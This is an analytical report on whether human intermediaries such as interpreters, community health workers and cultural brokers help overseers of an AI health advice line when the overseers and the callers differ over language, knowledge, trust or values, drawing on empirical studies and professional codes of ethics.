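# Human intermediaries in AI oversight when overseers and affected people hold different values

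## Overseers, affected people and the intermediaries between them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system in use and step in when its outputs could cause harm. For example, radiologists check software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and recruiters check software that ranks job applicants. The European Union's AI Act requires such checks for systems it classes as high-risk. An *overseer* is a person or body with authority to check, correct or stop a deployed AI system. The *affected people* are those whose lives the system's outputs change, whether or not they use it.

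Overseers and affected people may live far apart, speak different languages and want different things. One remedy is an *intermediary*, a person who carries information, explanations or objections between them. Hospitals use interpreters for this purpose, health ministries use community health workers, and aid agencies use cultural brokers. Researchers have studied these three occupations for much longer than they have studied AI oversight. Designers of an intermediary's role for an AI system will want to know what those studies found and how much of it applies to AI.

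### Detecting, judging, intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It describes a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. In its hospital example, a radiologist notices that a tool has misread a scan, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, and changes the report. This change is an *override*, a human decision that replaces or blocks an AI system's output. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns of errors across many patients, which no single scan would reveal, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for some kinds of cases.

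Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring step as signal detection, the term in perceptual psychology for picking a faint signal out of noise. The overseer gathers cues, such as a broken rule or an unusual run of outputs, until they add up to a reason to act. The cues have to reach the overseer, who then has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The interpretation depends on the overseer's prior beliefs and on how serious the consequences of errors and interventions seem.

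Signal detection theory sorts cases into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, which requires agreement about which cases contain the signal. Whether a brain is bleeding is a matter of fact, but whether a sentence was too blunt depends on who is asked. Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 answers from a health advice service. By the overseer's standard, 40 are bad because they leave out a serious risk, and the overseer catches 38 of them, a hit rate of 95 per cent. By the patients' standard, another 60 are bad because they raised the possibility of cancer with someone sitting alone at home. The overseer counts all 60 as correct rejections. Better training might help the overseer catch all 40, but it would not help with the 60. It could even add to them, since each corrected answer would state its risk outright.

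Values also affect when to intervene, even if both sides agree on what a bad output is. Let *p* be the probability that an output is bad, *M* the harm from letting a bad output stand, and *F* the harm from a needless intervention. If an intervention fully repairs a bad output, it is worth making when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks letting a bad output stand is nine times as bad as intervening needlessly should therefore act when *p* is above 10 per cent, while someone who weighs the two equally should act only above 50 per cent. They can make opposite decisions from the same evidence without either being mistaken.

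### Value gaps, language gaps and knowledge gaps

A *value gap* is a difference between overseers and affected people over which outcomes are good. It differs from a language gap, where one side cannot understand the other, and a knowledge gap, where one side lacks facts that the other has. A rough test is to imagine that both sides have a perfect translation and the same information. Any disagreement that remains is a value gap.

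Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of them providers of Western medicine, about their views on medical bad news, and published the results in JAMA. According to a summary in Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995), Navajo people believe that thought and language shape reality, so healing requires a person to think and talk "in the Beauty Way", which means keeping to the positive. On this view, a doctor who lists what could go wrong puts the patient at risk.

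The conflict was sharpest over advance directives, documents that state what care people want if they become unable to speak for themselves. Carrese and Rhodes asked 22 of the interviewees about them. Three found the idea somewhat acceptable, and ten would not discuss it because they thought it too dangerous. Clinicians had to follow both a federal law meant to encourage adults to write these documents and an Indian Health Service policy of respecting tribal beliefs in conversations about death.

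This value gap is partly a disagreement about facts, because the idea that naming a danger helps to bring it about is a belief about causes, and a doctor who shared it would keep quiet too. But neither side thinks it lacks information, and more information seems unlikely to settle the matter. Yewoubdar Beyene writes that among Ethiopians bad news should go first to a relative or close friend, who then tells the patient at a suitable time and place. This is a clearer case of a value gap, because the family and the doctor can agree completely about the tumour and still disagree about who should hear of it first.

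The Navajo study is small and more than thirty years old, and Carrese and Rhodes cautioned that some Navajos are comfortable with frank talk about risk or even expect it. Western-trained interviewees who worked for the Indian Health Service thought clinicians had to raise living wills in some way with every patient. But the sensitivity to such talk remains. For *Cultural elements underlying the community health representative*, Gampa, Smith and colleagues (2017) interviewed 16 community health workers on the Navajo Nation. One said that she and her colleagues never tell a client "this is going to happen to you". They describe what happens to other people who do the same thing, so the client still hears about the risk. In *Living with Rheumatic Heart Disease*, Yolŋu co-researchers, who are Aboriginal Australians, described distress at the unfamiliar language of risk, but they also wanted the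 information, in a form that left people feeling able to decide. Some apparent disputes about whether to tell people of a risk are therefore about how to tell them.

The best recent data suggest that such differences do not follow national borders, so overseers could not simply look up a country and adjust. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests in the local language (Hindi or English in India) and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in the values they expressed, for instance traditional against secular. The fourth was the default output of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Americans chose the default 61 per cent of the time, Italians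 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35.

People in different countries preferred different answers, but the survey does not establish that their values were the reason. On the value scales that the researchers tested, people differed widely within every country, and the scales did not explain variation between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the requests were everyday and non-political. Religion or family duty would have little bearing on which answer someone prefers to a question about travel plans. The spread from 61 to 35 could reflect tone or style as easily as values. The survey covers five countries and no small linguistic minority, so it shows the risk of guessing what a community wants more than it shows what any particular community wants.

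In its results, the English answers of 21 language models of the 2024–25 generation matched the values of only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. In Hindi, some of these models gave more answers that were traditional or stressed security. Overseers who test a system in their own language may therefore be checking different values from those its users encounter. Zhang and colleagues then released the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons between AI answers, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Participants also explained their choices in many of the comparisons.

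### The three occupations

An interpreter translates speech from one language into another during a conversation. Hospitals, courts and immigration offices employ interpreters directly or hire them through agencies. A *professional interpreter* interprets as a job, with or without formal training (studies differ on this), and an *ad hoc interpreter* is a relative, friend or bilingual staff member who steps in. The typical study of interpreters is a transcript study, in which researchers record a consultation, write out both languages, and compare each statement with its rendering. This method is good for counting omissions and distortions, but much less useful for deciding what an interpreter should do when an exact rendering would frighten the patient.

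A *community health worker* usually comes from the community they serve, links it to the health system and has less clinical training than a nurse. They typically visit homes, give advice, hand out supplies and refer people to clinics. *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* (Hodgins, Kok and colleagues, 2021) lists national programmes with more than 8 million workers in total, from 3 million volunteers in Ethiopia to about 2,000 health assistants in Zambia. Health ministries run nearly all of these programmes, though nongovernmental organisations employ most of the workers in South Africa and some in Bangladesh. On the Navajo Nation, the tribal health department employs about 100. Gampa and colleagues report that worker and client start building trust there at the first visit, when they exchange clan names and work out how they are related. But that trust has limits, and one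 worker described a client who claimed to be following her diet while her clinician reported the opposite. Randomised trials have tested many community health worker programmes, so this occupation has the strongest study designs. But these trials usually test the whole package of visits, advice and medicines, and seldom isolate how well workers carry messages between village and clinic.

A *cultural broker* explains each of two groups to the other and often negotiates between them. Aid agencies and clinics employ some people under that title, and many others do the work as part of another job or for their own family. In *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany*, an interview study, mediators talked about brokering more than any other part of their work, and they mostly described adapting to the patient rather than to the physician. *Refugee Family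 Health Brokers' (FHBs') Experiences with Health Care Providers* draws on the accounts of relatives who help refugees deal with American clinics. One recalled a mother who "almost died from just hearing the news" that she had cancer; another wanted doctors to ask the family first whether to tell the patient at all. Most of what scholars know about brokers comes from interviews like these and from ethnography, in which a researcher spends months among the people being studied. Some field experiments also vary who delivers a message or a programme and measure what changes. Interviews provide rich detail, but they rely on brokers' accounts of their own conduct, and brokers who distort messages have little reason to mention it.

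### An example: the advice line

In a hypothetical case, a regional health authority runs an AI advice line for a minority-language community. People describe their symptoms by text or voice, and the system advises them in their own language. The authority's overseers want the system to state risks plainly to the patient, but many families want the risks softened or want a relative to hear them first. An intermediary who knows the language reviews conversations and complaints and reports to the overseers.

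A 62-year-old woman writes to an AI advice line that she has seen blood in her stool for three weeks. The system answers that this can be a sign of bowel cancer and that she should see a doctor within two weeks. The overseers consider this an excellent answer. Her son agrees with the medical content but complains that the system should have urged her to make the appointment and let a doctor raise the possibility of cancer with the family in the room.

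There are reasons for both positions. A patient who does not know why an appointment is urgent may skip it, and plain disclosure is an entrenched professional norm in some countries. The review *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* cites a survey of cancer specialists in which 98 per cent of the Americans considered it their responsibility to tell the patient the diagnosis. The survey does not support a simple contrast between the two countries, however, because only 16 per cent of the Japanese specialists deferred disclosure to the family, compared with 7 per cent of the Americans. The two groups differed far more over stigma, with 63 per cent of the Japanese and 7 per cent of the Americans fearing what would follow if the community learned of the illness.

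The woman has not complained, and her son may not want what she wants. According to *Discussing personalized prognosis in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a guide for doctors who treat a fatal nerve disease, families of non-Western patients with an immigrant background often prefer to shield the patient. Some of these patients want to know their life expectancy, while others would rather the doctor spoke first, or only, with the family. An intermediary who reports that "the community wants it softened" may be passing on the views of sons and daughters rather than those of patients.

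### Where the comparison breaks down

An interpreter hears the whole of one conversation, while the advice-line intermediary judges how a system behaves over thousands of conversations and reads only some of them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note that overseers can check every output, check a sample, or check when an affected person asks. The intermediary relies on a sample and on complaints, which mislead in different ways.

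A random sample can miss a rare pattern. If the system handles one conversation in a hundred badly and the intermediary reads 200, the chance of missing every bad one is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. If the rate is one in 500, the chance is 67 per cent. Complaints can reveal rare harms, and Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued at the seminar that users often find harms that expert audits miss, particularly harms to marginalised groups. But complaints come from people who know how to complain and feel entitled to, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how common a problem is.

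Intermediaries also differ in when they can act. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates overseers who can shape a decision while it is being made from those who can only correct it afterwards, for example by reading logs. An interpreter who sees that a patient is upset can warn the doctor before the doctor continues, but an intermediary who reads a transcript can respond only after the affected person has read the AI's words.

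Finally, the intermediary reports patterns as well as single statements. A researcher can compare an interpreter's rendering with the original sentence and count what was left out. A report such as "Older women stop replying once the system mentions cancer" has no original sentence to compare it with, so checking it means counting cases across many conversations. The advice line keeps those conversations, whereas most consulting rooms do not. A mistaken report about a pattern can also affect more people than an interpreter's mistake, which usually misleads the people in one room. If the overseers act on the report, it changes the answers that every later caller receives.

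## Deciding whether an intermediary is needed

An intermediary costs money and can mislead the overseers, so a health authority should first ask whether its advice line needs one. That depends on why the overseers and the callers are at odds. The cause may be a language gap, which a better translation should fix, or a knowledge gap, which a fuller explanation should fix. It may also be a value gap, or a *trust gap*, in which people understand the advice and want the same outcome as the adviser but doubt the adviser's competence or motives.

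One way to tell these causes apart is to remove them in turn, starting with the cheapest to fix. Suppose 100 callers have complained that the answers are too blunt. A translator rewords the answers, and 30 callers withdraw their complaints because the original wording was rude only in their language. The system then explains why an appointment is urgent, and 20 more withdraw. A local doctor whom the callers know repeats the same advice, and another 15 accept it. The remaining 35 probably disagree with the overseers over values. Real complaints would be harder to sort, since a caller who distrusts the authority may well say that she dislikes its tone. But an authority that skips these steps could hire a cultural broker when it only needed a better translation.

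Even for the 35, two options are simpler than an intermediary. In *direct consultation*, the authority asks affected people what they want, through a survey, a panel or a question in the conversation itself. A *matched overseer* comes from the affected community and has the power to correct the system. Both options avoid the risk that an intermediary will lose or alter a message.

### Overseers' own preferences

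A value gap would matter less if overseers could put their own preferences aside and apply the callers' standard. A large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, bears on whether they can. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant did sums for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and played a trust game, which stood in for repaying a loan. In the game, the applicant received 100 units of experimental money, an investment turned them into 300, and the applicant chose how much to send back.

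The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" adviser used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" adviser left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. No adviser was given to 460 of them, while 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. Before choosing, they all stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those with an adviser saw its grades and the reasons for them, and the researchers told them whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

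The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the adviser graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the fair and generic advisers equally often. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), shows that lenders with the generic adviser got back 110 units per loan on average, but would have got 120 by always following it. Professionals without an adviser did no better than chance.

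The advice still had some influence on who got the job or the loan. Without an adviser, the professionals on average favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair adviser removed the preference for women, while the generic adviser turned it into a preference for men and pushed choices further towards Germans. But German professionals remained biased against Italians with the fair adviser. Most Germans had said they preferred German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Professionals' stated preferences predicted their choices about equally well whichever adviser they had, or if they had none.

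Asking the professionals about their own conduct would have revealed little of this. Those with the fair adviser rated it no fairer than the others rated the generic one, and those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its advice.

Other overseers may defer more. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated AI models with racial preferences, and the biased recommendations changed their decisions. How far people defer probably varies with the task and with how the advice looks on the screen. Whether overseers defer a lot or a little, the decision reflects the AI's preferences, the overseer's, or some mixture, rather than the affected people's own standard.

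Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who distinguished their own biases from those of their employers and of society. They saw their job as representing the employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. One interviewee in German finance wondered whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." A sample of 13 volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is. But the interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that some would have applied a different standard if their employer had given them one.

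The home bias in these results suggests that Italian applicants would do better with matched, Italian overseers. But an Italian overseer employed by the bank may still apply the bank's standard, and favouring one's compatriots is different from knowing what they value. The experiment did not include an intermediary or ask the applicants what they considered a fair choice. It is therefore good evidence that a human check can leave a value gap open, but it does not show which remedy would close that gap.

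### What intermediaries achieve

The strongest evidence that intermediaries help comes from IMPaCT, a community health worker programme that Shreya Kangovi and colleagues developed in Philadelphia. *Effects of a standardized community health worker intervention on hospitalization* (Vasan, Morgan and colleagues, 2020) pooled three randomised trials with 1,340 patients, most of them Black and with household incomes below $15,000. The workers asked patients about their lives, drew up a plan around each patient's goals and helped carry it out. One worker arranged free services at a local beauty shop for a depressed single mother who never looked after herself.

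The 674 patients with a community health worker spent 849 days in hospital, about a third fewer per patient than the 660 with usual care, who spent 1,258 days. The programme cost roughly $1,499 per patient per year. The workers were explicitly told that keeping people out of hospital was not their job.

This gives some hope that an intermediary can serve both sides, but the case was an easy one because few patients want to be in hospital and the health system would rather they stayed well. The trials don't show what a worker can achieve when a patient wants something the hospital opposes. Like most trials of community health workers, they also tested a whole package of help rather than just carrying messages.

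A later trial in Portland, Oregon, resembles the advice line more closely because the workers mostly used phone calls and texts. Vasan, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Standardized Community Health Worker Intervention on Health Care Utilization*, randomised 1,230 adults and found that patients with a worker had fewer hospital days at six months, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at nine or twelve months. Emergency visits did not change. The patients with a worker had started with more hospital days than the control group, about 280 against 201 per 1,000 members per month. Because the analysis compared changes over time, some of the apparent benefit may be a return to usual levels after a period of unusually high hospital use. Knowles, Vasan and colleagues (2025) followed the programme at five sites. Three sites kept it running successfully for three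 years and had fewer hospital visits.

The evidence that interpreters help is stronger for communication than for health. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies, 30 of them American, in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*. In one study, the share of patients with limited English who gave adequate informed consent to surgery rose from 29 to 54 per cent after a hospital put interpreter phones at the bedside, though it was still lower than among English speakers. In another, 24.3 per cent of patients without an interpreter at admission and discharge returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 14.9 per cent of those who had one at both points, but three other studies found no such link. Results on length of stay also conflicted. In one study, the patients whose doctors used interpreters stayed longest, but they were also the sickest,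 so a simple comparison is misleading. Kwan and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality.

Intercultural mediators, who interpret between languages and explain each side's customs and expectations, come closest to the role needed when values differ. Hans Verrept reviewed 82 documents about them for the World Health Organization's European office in *What are the roles of intercultural mediators in health care* (2019). Verrept found that mediators improved communication and relations between patients and staff, and that in one Spanish hospital they reduced the discrimination migrants perceived. In Madrid, mediators who met migrant women one to one detected more than twice as many cases of gender violence as other professionals. An Italian HIV helpline received many more calls from migrants while mediators answered in their languages, and fewer after the project ended. But Verrept found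 no evidence on whether mediators improve patients' health, and no studies of their cost-effectiveness.

He also found that mediators could make matters worse. In 92 consultations at two Italian clinics, mediators often took over the conversation and left migrant patients to answer only yes or no. Another study described mediators who made decisions for patients, and a third found that brokers overstated the role of culture, which strengthened their position as experts on it. Some patients in French mental health services feared that a mediator's presence would reduce them to a stereotype. An authority that hires someone to explain cultural differences may therefore be told about differences that its callers would not recognise.

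### Matched professionals and direct consultation

An experiment in Oakland, California, shows what can happen without an intermediary. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) randomly assigned Black men to Black or non-Black male doctors. According to a summary by the Advisory Board (2018), a health care research firm, the researchers recruited 1,374 men at 20 barbershops and two flea markets and offered five free services: a blood pressure reading, a body mass index calculation, a cholesterol test, a diabetes test and a flu shot. The men chose which services they wanted before meeting the doctor and could choose again afterwards.

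The two groups made similar choices before meeting their doctors, but afterwards the men with Black doctors were much more likely to accept every service, so something in the meeting must have made the difference. J-PAL's *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services* reports that 60 per cent of men with a non-Black doctor had their BMI measured, and that a Black doctor raised this by 16 percentage points. The effect was larger for more invasive services, such as the diabetes and cholesterol tests. The men also talked more with Black doctors about other health problems. Projecting from the men's choices, Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could cut the gap between Black and white men in deaths from cardiovascular disease by 19 per cent.

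The Oakland gap looks like one of trust or communication. Doctors in both groups offered the same tests, and the experimenters counted acceptance as success. If the men had good reasons to refuse a test, a more persuasive doctor would have made a value gap worse, even though the higher acceptance rate would have looked like progress. The experiment supports trying a matched professional where people doubt the adviser, but it gives little evidence about whether such a professional would defend the community's wishes against the profession's.

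Recruiting a professional who shares the affected people's background may not remove the need for an intermediary. Years of training can give that professional the same standards as the other overseers, as the views of the Western-trained Navajo interviewees on living wills suggest. A small language community may also have no clinician to recruit. Where language is the only problem, though, a professional who speaks the affected people's language may do as well as an interpreter. Kwan and colleagues cite a study in which families understood a child's diagnosis equally well with either.

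Direct consultation avoids the problem of divided standards, but its results depend on who answers. In the Philadelphia trials, 46 per cent of eligible patients did not take part. Participants were on average six years younger than non-participants and more often women. In Portland, 60 per cent declined or could not be reached. Accepting months of help is a bigger commitment than answering a survey, but a survey of callers would probably also miss many of the people whose wishes are hardest to guess.

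### Could a model do the job?

Current language models can translate and give medical advice, so perhaps the advice line can manage without a human intermediary. This argument is strong for gaps in language and knowledge, and a study from Rwanda supports it. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. Nurses screened 7,143 questions and kept 5,609. Local general practitioners and senior nurses answered most of these, as did five language models.

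Six senior doctors then scored the answers to a random sample of 524 questions on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 506 of these questions, about a tenth of the collection. All five models beat the clinicians. The best two, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5, and Gemini-2 outscored the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. One model could not produce usable answers in Kinyarwanda, but the other four scored only 0.15 points lower in that language and still beat the clinicians. An answer from a model cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 from a general practitioner. An advice line would therefore struggle to justify an intermediary whose main task was to supply medical facts. The case against one has probably become stronger since, because these models are now well behind the best available, though both human and AI interpreters still make mistakes.

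The scores are much weaker evidence about a value gap. The criteria closest to it were whether an answer took account of local culture and resources and whether it avoided demographic bias. The models did better than the clinicians on both, but only doctors rated the answers, not patients or community health workers. A doctor could give full marks to an answer that names cancer outright, and the patient's family could still object to it.

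The average can also hide a low score on local context. An answer that scored 5 on ten criteria and 1 on local context would average 51/11, or about 4.6, which is higher than either leading model's overall average. When two doctors' scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the case, and the researchers dropped the 18 questions on which the doctors still disagreed. This procedure is a reasonable way to measure medical quality but a poor way to look for a value gap, because a value gap would appear as lasting disagreement between informed people.

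The Rwandan study also already had an intermediary. A community health worker had turned each patient's situation into a question, following instructions to include the symptoms, the history and what the worker had done. The models answered these questions in place of a clinician, but the study did not test whether they could also replace the health worker.

A more ambitious version of the objection is that the model could ask callers directly about their values. Before explaining what the bleeding might mean, it could ask the 62-year-old woman whether she wants to hear the possible causes now, hear them from a doctor, or have her son present. Her answer could reveal a difference between her wishes and her son's that an intermediary would miss. But a caller who hears such a question may guess that the news is bad. The overseers would also have to allow the question. If they believe that every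 patient should hear the risk at once, a more capable model will not resolve the dispute, because the dispute is about what the model should do.

### The choice for the advice line

The son accepts the medical content, so his complaint does not come from a lack of knowledge. Nobody has asked his mother how she would like to hear about a serious risk, so the authority's easiest next step is to ask her and other callers. If most want a plain answer, the dispute is mainly with relatives. If many want the risk softened, the authority can show the overseers the results and let the system offer a choice. An intermediary becomes worthwhile if callers will not tell an official body what they want, or if the overseers cannot understand the answers without someone who knows the community.

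| Gap | Likely sign on the advice line | First remedy | Reason to add an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Complaints stop after a careful retranslation | Improve the translation | Nobody on the staff can check the translation |
| Knowledge | Callers do not see why the appointment is urgent | Rewrite the explanation | Callers need practical help to act on it |
| Trust | Callers act only when someone they know repeats the advice | Recruit a clinician from the community as a matched overseer | No such clinician is available, or callers see the clinician as the authority's representative |
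| Values, and callers will state their wishes | Callers say they want to hear risks in different ways | Ask each caller, and let the system act on the answer | Overseers reject the callers' wishes or misunderstand them |
| Values, and callers will not state their wishes | Callers stop replying, or relatives speak for them | Appoint an intermediary, and keep asking callers directly as a check | Already the first remedy |

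## Defining the role: messenger, explainer, broker or advocate

A health authority that appoints an intermediary for its advice line has to decide what that person may do with the messages they carry. Researchers who study interpreters usually distinguish four roles. A *conduit* passes on exactly what each speaker said. A *clarifier* also explains words the listener may not understand, or asks the speaker to rephrase them. A *cultural broker* explains the customs and expectations behind the words. An *advocate* speaks for one party's interests, even when that party has not asked.

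Suppose the 62-year-old woman's son writes to the authority, "You should not have used that word to my mother while she was alone." The intermediary would give the overseers a different report in each role.

| Role | What the intermediary sends to the overseers |
|---|---|
| Conduit | A full translation of the sentence and nothing else |
| Clarifier | The translation, and a note that the son, when asked, said "that word" was "cancer" |
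| Cultural broker | The translation, and a note that many families in the community expect a relative to hear such news first |
| Advocate | A request that the system stop naming cancer to callers who are alone |

The conduit's report is faithful, but an overseer could take "that word" for an insult or a mistranslation. The clarifier removes the doubt without taking a side. The broker's note may explain why the son is upset, but it relies on a generalisation that the overseers cannot check against his message. The advocate turns one relative's complaint into a proposed rule, although nobody has asked the mother whether she wants it.

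### What researchers recommend and what interpreters do

Few researchers recommend a strict conduit role for healthcare interpreters. *Interpreter Reports on Patient and Family Behaviour Impacting on the Healthcare Interpreter* (Crezee, Jülich and Zucchi, 2024) cites a 2014 review in which only two of 34 articles recommended one. The reviewers selected these articles from 1,121 references, excluding those that made recommendations without empirical evidence. Of the other 32, 22 described the interpreter as a manager or clarifier, 18 as a cultural broker, 13 as a patient advocate and six as a mediator, with many naming more than one role. These figures reflect what researchers wrote, not which role serves patients best. The reviewers concluded that data were lacking and that the field had no common understanding of the role.

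The conduit role is still the most discussed in debates about interpreters. *Interpreting in healthcare* (Bhalla, Iltis and colleagues, 2026) mapped 112 publications on the ethical issues that arise with trained interpreters. The conduit role came up in 101 of them, the broker role in 58 and the advocate role in 53. Most raised the problem that an interpreter cannot be a strict conduit and also a broker or advocate.

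Interpreters feel the same tension. *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany* is based on interviews with ten mediators and 15 physicians who also interpret, none of whom were shown the four roles beforehand. Every interviewee mentioned some feature of the conduit role, such as accuracy or neutrality. But some also described softening doctors' blunt statements, and one said he skips whatever he thinks is irrelevant because the conversation would otherwise drag on.

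Advocacy came up least often. In one case, a paediatrician who could not read a Syrian vaccination card decided to give the child every vaccine again. The mediator, who had medical training, told the mother this was wrong and then, speaking for herself, asked the doctor about testing the child's antibodies instead. The interviews show that mediators do such things but not how often. The interviewees were volunteers, probably more reflective than most, and their training ranged from none to a six-month course.

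An observational study in a Spanish hospital found similar results. Researchers examined 66 moments, before, during and after consultations, when interpreters were alone with patients. The interpreters engaged with the patient in 59 of them, acting, for instance, as a companion, a mediator or a guide to the hospital. Sometimes this saved time or helped the doctor take a history later. But the study covered only six interpreters, four of them student interns, and keeping a worried patient company is a much smaller departure from the conduit role than changing a doctor's words.

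None of this shows that interpreters *should* leave the conduit role. Some also skip things to save time, and the fact that they do so is not a reason to recommend it.

### The case for exact words

One argument for the conduit role is that people have a right to be heard in their own words. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American professional body, includes this right in its revised code of ethics. NCIHC's *Core Values* calls it *communicative autonomy*, meaning that patients speak for themselves and say what they want in their own way. If the son is angry, he may want the overseers to know it. The overseers will read every word of a rude message written in the majority language, so it seems unfair to tone down the same message from a minority-language caller.

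Exact words also give the listener better evidence. According to NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), the purpose of accuracy is to let others know precisely what each speaker has said. Overseers especially need to know this because they may change the answers that thousands of people receive. A conduit is also predictable, so a caller can choose her words knowing that they will arrive unchanged.

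The conduit role can even protect patients from their own families. In Crezee and colleagues' survey of 233 accredited interpreters in Australia, one recalled a patient's daughters asking that the word "cancer" not be used, even if that was the doctor's diagnosis. An interpreter who agreed would have sided with the daughters on a question that was their mother's to decide. Crezee and colleagues cite research in which most patients wanted to know their chances of a cure and how far the disease had spread. This mother may have felt differently, but the research is a good reason not to let her daughters decide for her.

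### Where exact words fail

Literal translation can fail when the two sides assume different things. A mediator in the German study described doctors asking Afghan teenagers from small villages whether they were allergic to anything. Many did not know what an allergy was. Even if an interpreter translated perfectly, the doctor might get a confident "no" from a patient who had not understood the question. A physician in the same study said that migrant patients who are told the risks of a treatment often think these will definitely happen to them, so doctors have to repeat that the risks are only possibilities.

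Sometimes no neutral word is available. A 1997 article by Joseph Kaufert and Robert Putsch drew attention to interpreters caught in disagreements over truth-telling and consent. *Bioethics for clinicians* (Ellerby, McKenzie and colleagues, 2000), which Kaufert co-wrote, describes such a case. A urologist tells an interpreter and the son of a patient, Mr A, that Mr A has advanced cancer that is spreading to the bone, and that trying to cure it would probably cause more risk and discomfort than relieving the pain. The interpreter starts to translate, but the son interrupts and says he will talk to his father himself. He also objects to the Ojibway word the interpreter has used for cancer, "manitoc", which evokes being eaten.

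The son objected both to the word and to the person saying it, and a more exact translation would have solved neither problem. But once he took over, the urologist had to trust him to explain the diagnosis and the treatment to Mr A, unless the interpreter listened and reported back. Any consent Mr A then gave would have been based on his son's explanation.

Who delivers the news is also a problem in Nunavik, an Inuit region of northern Quebec. *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* describes how health teams often expect interpreters to break the news of deaths and terminal diagnoses. The community traditionally gives this task to leaders and elders, whose experience prepares them for a family's grief, so by that custom even a perfect translation comes from the wrong person. One interpreter called being caught in the middle "a very lonely experience".

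Clifford (2005), in *Healthcare interpreting and informed consent*, argues that interpreters sometimes need to intervene, but should do so only if they have the expertise. Beyond the language skills they are hired for, they need to know how communication differs between cultures and which ethical principles govern medical conversations in different communities, and they need to be skilled at building professional relationships.

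Much of the dispute depends on whether the listener can tell the message from the interpreter's additions. This is difficult in a consultation, where every explanation takes time from the conversation and the doctor may not understand any of it. The advice-line intermediary works mostly in writing and can send the exact words and an explanation side by side. Overseers therefore lose little by allowing explanations, as long as the intermediary labels them. Even with labels, the intermediary still chooses which complaints to pass on, and a report about a pattern has no single original to quote.

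### What the professional codes allow

Interpreters' codes of ethics are meant to leave some room for judgement without letting interpreters take over. The *California Standards for Healthcare Interpreters* (2002), from the California Healthcare Interpreters Association (CHIA), cover the same four roles under slightly different names and rank them by how complex and controversial they are. Interpreters who stop translating to speak for themselves have to say so, for example with "The interpreter would like to say…". Advocacy comes last in the ranking and is optional. Before trying it, interpreters should consider what the patient needs, what the options are, who could make the change and whether the patient agrees. CHIA warns that staff may resent the interpreter and treat the patient worse, and that the interpreter may end up making the patient's decisions.

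CHIA still offers its 2002 California standards, and state regulations have accepted them since 2009 as a standard for interpreters who work with health plans. The training provider InterpreterEd dates the release of NCIHC's revision to autumn 2025, although one version on the council's website is still labeled "Revision Draft".

Under NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code*, interpreters should judge each action by its likely results in the situation, not by rigid rules. But NCIHC's *Principles and Standards* sets a high bar for advocacy, permitting it when there is "objective and verifiable evidence" that someone risks serious, imminent and avoidable physical or emotional harm, and nobody has addressed it.

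This rule would let the advice-line intermediary speak up if the system told a caller with crushing chest pain to rest until Monday. It probably would not cover an answer that mentions cancer to a woman who is alone, unless she was in serious distress. An intermediary who followed the rule strictly would have to keep quiet about most of the value gaps the authority hired them to report. CHIA's test is broader and includes whether the patient agrees, which is useful here. Neither code fits the job exactly. CHIA, for instance, treats advocacy for whole groups as outside the interpreted conversation, but the advice-line intermediary's reports are largely about patterns across a group.

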